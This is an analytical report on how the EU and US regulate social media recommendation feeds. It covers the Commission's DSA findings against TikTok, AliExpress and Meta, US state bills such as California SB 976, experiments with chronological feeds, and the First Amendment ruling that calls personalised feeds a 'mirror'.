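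TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A month later, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission had still published only a summary, which did not name the articles it thought TikTok had broken. Outsiders therefore could not judge the findings for themselves.

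### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the ranking itself. The Commission says that when a user keeps watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the For You feed treats this as interest and supplies more of them. Its investigators excluded illegal videos and ones that broke TikTok's rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that they looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day", where one video is harmless but several hundred may not be.

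TikTok has several tools against this, and the Commission considers all of them ineffective. "Dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos, leave too many in the feed. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The "not interested" button stops working after a while because, in the Commission's account, the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's stated choice.

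For example, suppose a value model scores each video by taking the probability that a user watches it to the end and subtracting twice the probability that the user presses "not interested". A dieting video with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.40, and a cooking video with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 scores 0.28. The dieting video ranks higher even though the user is ten times as likely to reject it. The penalty's weight would have to rise from 2 to more than about 3.3 to reverse the order.

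The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. Stray and colleagues suggested similar wording for non-profiled feeds. It is unclear whether TikTok could comply by removing predicted viewing time from the value model while still using past viewing to predict likes and shares. Removing viewing time from those predictions too would be a much larger change, because TikTok users actively respond to only about one video in twenty.

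Martin reports that officials obtained internal documents and data, and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm, which is plausible because a regulator can observe repetition directly. It is harder to tell whether repetition damages mental health, because people who already feel low may seek out sad videos. Experts can judge that a stream of such videos is risky, but following real users over time would measure the effect better.

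The Commission may not need to prove that TikTok's feed made a particular person ill, because Articles 34 and 35 oblige TikTok to assess and reduce risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm well-being, which helps the Commission's case. But TikTok grouped this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges, and gave the whole group a single score of "medium" after safeguards. It supported the score by citing removals of videos that broke its rules. These removals are not evidence that dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules.

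TikTok may well have better evidence. Martin writes that Bloomberg reported on an internal review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022. Comparing the control group with everyone else, as in the holdout experiments described earlier, could show how much the changes reduced repetition. The case is also a grim example of why such experiments need an exception for safety measures.

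Outside tests support the Commission on the ranking. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026), by an author from Amnesty International, describes the organisation's finding that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such research, and called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

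TikTok does not say in its report how much repetition it tolerates, and Dittmer complains that regulators have not set clear standards either. In mid-November TikTok still had to submit its formal reply. The Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, before it can decide on a breach and a fine. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok so far, without far-reaching consequences for the company.

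### AliExpress, Meta and the next law

The Commission has made more progress where the law already defines which items are illegal. On 20 July 2026 it fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine up to then, for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, AliExpress had not properly examined how its recommender and advertising systems spread such products, and the Commission found in its tests many that the site had recommended or advertised before removing them. AliExpress had relied on a single numerical indicator, which did not properly measure whether its moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning. TikTok's use of removal figures had a similar weakness, but in the AliExpress case investigators could count counterfeit goods and unsafe toys without psychiatric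 expertise.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and has reportedly said it will appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The company had until 20 October to submit a plan to correct the breach. The Board then had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide, so the decision is due around 20 December 2026.

The Commission's preliminary findings of 10 July 2026 on Facebook and Instagram resemble its February findings on TikTok. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable. The demand about the recommender is also difficult to enforce, since Meta could cut the weight the system gives to comments by 1% and truthfully say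 it had complied. Meta can contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials told journalists the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. If the word "solely" stays in the final law, a platform could comply by adding one survey-based prediction to its value model with a tiny weight, which would leave the order of the feed almost unchanged.

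## US bills on feed algorithms and the First Amendment

The United States came closest to a law like the DSA in February 2022, when Representative Lori Trahan introduced the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act. The bill would have required large platforms to assess risks and undergo independent audits, and created a new bureau of the Federal Trade Commission to supervise them and arrange access to data for researchers. Congress never voted on it. Since then, most activity has been in the states, where legislators have written narrower bills that each regulate a particular step in the ranking process.

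| Law or bill | What it changes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Personal data used to rank minors' feeds | Law since 2024; judge refused to block it in August 2026; companies appealed |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | The same | Law since 2024; attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3454 | Disclosure and the default objective | Introduced February 2026; in committee in March |
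| Minnesota SF 4380 and HF 3980 | The same | Introduced in both chambers in early 2026 |
| Alabama HB 171 | Some of the same provisions | Introduced in early 2026 |
| Algorithm Accountability Act (federal) | Liability for injury and death | Introduced November 2025 |
| Arkansas Act 901 | Liability for several listed harms | Law since 2025; trade group sued that year |

### What the bills change

SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a platform may give a minor a feed that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the minor or the minor's device. For now, this applies only to users the platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also follow the attorney general's rules for assessing age.

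In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) lists the exceptions in California's law. A platform may still respond to a search, and it may show posts from creators whom the user has expressly asked to see, so a feed of followed accounts probably complies. California's drafters thus avoided the uncertainty about followed accounts in the DSA's rule on profiling.

However, the law does not restrict the value model. A platform that can't use a teenager's history can still predict how an average user will respond to a post and apply the same weights. In the earlier example, the provocative post would still come first if the average user were as likely to reply to it as the user described there. A feed of the site's most replied-to posts would also comply with SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act.

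New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar design and takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules.

The Illinois and Minnesota bills allow personalisation but try to change its purpose. Both follow the Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill, which would require platforms to disclose weights, make long-term user value the default objective and run year-long holdout experiments. The idea has some appeal in both parties, as a Republican filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) and the Minnesota sponsors are Democrats. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* calls the Minnesota bills the most significant effort of the year's legislative cycle.

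The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) would let each user claim $5,000 per violation of these duties, or actual damages if they are higher. A platform with a million users in Minnesota and the wrong default setting could in theory owe $5 billion. That liability would depend on the word "maximize", but the bill gives no test for telling a feed that maximises a survey score from one that only raises it.

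The bill also classes "indications of approval or disapproval" as engagement, which does not count as evidence of long-term value. Read literally, the bill would also exclude a tap on "not interested", even though the European Commission wants TikTok to take this kind of signal more seriously. Platforms would have to give users a separate way to state their preferences.

Liability laws let companies design their own algorithms and let people sue over the harm that results. The federal bill, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death. Arkansas prohibits algorithms that a platform knows, or should know, cause a user to develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform, among other harms. If harm to one user in ten thousand is enough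 to break the Arkansas law, probably every large feed breaks it, and no test before launch could show that a feed complies.

Proving the cause in a single case is harder. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 in 100,000 teenagers develop a disorder each year without a personalised feed and 13 in 100,000 do with one. Across millions of users, that is serious harm. But if nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that the feed caused any one of them is 3 in 13, or about 23%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so the feed would have to more than double the rate before statistics alone could meet that standard. Under a duty of reasonable care, the case also depends partly on what the company knew and did, so internal experiments such as TikTok's control group are valuable evidence.

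### Do non-personalised feeds help?

The largest trial took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting adults to their usual feed or a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

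The participants were heavier users than average. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day on Facebook than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79), though some of the time saved went to other apps. The chronological group also saw much less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their feeds rose by more than two-thirds. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge.

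In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ranked feed in the trial may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

A newer experiment suggests another reason for the lack of political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching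 to the chronological feed.

Nearly everyone in the 2020 trial had used ranked feeds for years, so the trial measured only the effect of turning ranking off. SB 976 could therefore make more difference to a child opening a first account than to a 16-year-old whose followed accounts already reflect years of recommendations. That is a guess, because both trials studied adults and mainly political outcomes, while California's legislature was worried about sleep, depression and self-harm. The drop in time spent is the result most relevant to the legislature's case.

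Some evidence also supports changing the ranking objective. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate posts from both their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but people may also have seen fewer views from the other side.

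In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The result is clearer than any from the chronological trials, but a legislature would have great difficulty requiring this kind of reranking, because the state would be deciding which political posts people see less of.

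### The "mirror" ruling

The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech, and the platforms say that arranging a feed is speech. Their main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority held that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to its main feed. In a footnote, it left open whether the same is true of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

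NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged SB 976 soon after the governor signed it. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block the feed rules. Eighteen scholars and experts in law and technology had joined a brief that EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed in support of California. The judges wanted to know how far each platform's feed expressed the platform's own message rather than users' preferences, and a trade group could not answer for its members. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and supplied engineers' descriptions of their systems. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the judge used this detail against them.

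On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the rules. He noted that all three companies described the message of their feeds as some version of "we think you will find this content interesting". In his view, an algorithm determines what "this content" is, and nobody at the company decides that cats are good and that a certain user should see more of them. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

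Davila contrasted this with moderation, in which people write down that they do not want nudity or hate speech on their platform. He found that the companies themselves describe the two as separate steps. Each system first removes posts that break the rules and then ranks the rest for the user, and SB 976 affects only the ranking.

The judge's distinction between judging content and predicting what users want does not fully match how feeds are built. When platforms demote borderline posts, the demotion can enter the same score as the predictions. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights, Users' Interests*, objects that feeds "inextricably blend" judgments about content with guesses about what users want. SB 976 itself draws a clearer line than the judge did. A platform can keep demoting gory videos for everyone, even in the middle of the ranking process,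 because doing so uses no information about the individual user.

Because Davila found that personalised feeds were not expressive, California did not have to show that they harm children or that the law would help. The experiments on feeds therefore did not affect the result. If the appeal court decides that feeds are expressive, the state will have to justify its restriction, and the shortage of trials on minors will make that harder.

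### Do the weights express anything?

Davila describes Meta's value model and finds the decision to maximise engagement inexpressive, but he does not consider the individual weights. These weights are the weakest point in the comparison with a mirror. In the example of the two posts, lowering the weight on replies reversed their order, although the user and the predictions stayed the same. What the user sees therefore depends on more than the user's interests.

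A choice can matter a lot without expressing anything, though. Putting milk at the back of a supermarket affects what people buy, but few customers would call the layout a statement. A weight of 10 on replies applies equally to posts about cats, taxes and elections, and users can't see it. The companies would have a better case if they could name a view the weight conveys, beyond the belief that replies indicate interest.

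Some ranking weights come closer to editorial judgment. With "meaningful social interactions", Facebook openly favoured some sources over others. A company that gives weight to whether a post is "good for the world", or to the credibility of its source, is also judging content, even if the judgment comes from a survey. Davila himself cites a Supreme Court case about a parade in which the justices said that protected expression does not need a narrow, easily stated message. Courts could reasonably treat a feed with such weights as closer to a newspaper than a feed based on predicted clicks, which is closer to a reflection of its users' behaviour. To make that distinction, they would need to see the weights, which none of the three companies much wants to publish.

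### Teenagers' right to receive speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that minors have their own right to find and read what other people post, and that recommendations are one of the main ways they do it. This argument does not depend on whether platforms are speaking. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief along these lines that EFF filed in September with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation.

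The companies had also raised this right, and Davila rejected the argument. He relied partly on his finding that the feeds are not expressive, but this does not quite answer the argument, because the posts in the feeds are certainly speech. His better reply is that SB 976 removes no content and minors can still search for it.

Search works well for teenagers who know what to look for. But a teenager with an illness they cannot name, or a doubt about their religion, may find the right people only through a recommendation, and might hesitate to ask a parent for consent. The law still allows recommendations that do not use personal data, though, so its effect is to make speech harder for minors to find. Researchers could measure the size of this effect, for example by giving teenagers feeds that do and don't use their personal data and counting how many useful accounts they discover with each.

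The companies appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that in August Davila also refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, finding no irreparable harm. The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The latest reported step is California's 6 October response, in which the attorney general called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).

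California's legislature passed AB 1709 without waiting for the outcome, and the governor signed it in September. The law prohibits addictive features for users under 16. It began as a complete ban on social media for children, according to EPIC (2026). DanvilleSanRamon reports that EFF thinks the definition of "addictive features" is so broad that the law still amounts to a ban. Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November with largely the same arguments, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

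### What the ruling means for the other bills

Whether a feed is the platform's speech also affects lawsuits over harm. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2024 another appeals court allowed the mother of a ten-year-old to sue TikTok over a "blackout challenge" video. It reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 does not cover them. On this view, a platform could have First Amendment or Section 230 protection for its recommendations, but not both. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's analysis, notes that Davila's order calls this trade-off into question. A platform could now lose the First Amendment argument in California and still face claims over its design. The highest court in Massachusetts has held that Section 230 does not bar such claims.

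Disclosure requirements may be hard to defend. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because it compelled them to speak about controversial matters. A table of weights is more factual, which should help Illinois and Minnesota. But the same court also looks closely at rules about what appears on the screen. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, it left the feed rules of California's SB 976 standing, so for now the state can stop platforms from using a teenager's past likes to rank posts. The state can't currently require platforms to hide like counts by default, because the court found that rule probably unconstitutional.

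A law that specifies what platforms must optimise for should hold up fairly well under Davila's reasoning. If choosing engagement as the goal expresses nothing, replacing it with users' considered preferences doesn't suppress any message from the platform. YouTube told the court that it already optimises for "long-term user satisfaction", and Davila found no expression in that either. Minnesota's bill also lets users fill in the blank in his sentence, and minors would still get recommendations, which weakens the objection based on their right to receive speech.

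The reasoning would not support a law that required more civil posts or a balance of left and right, since *Moody* rejected Texas's attempt to correct the mix of views on platforms. German-style content diversity standards would probably fail for the same reason. Even Minnesota's objective rests on a judgment that what people want on reflection is better for them than what they click on, and a court could treat this as the state's editorial policy. If the Ninth Circuit decides that personalised feeds are expressive, California will have to defend a restriction that a parent can waive, while Minnesota would have to defend one that covers every adult in the state.
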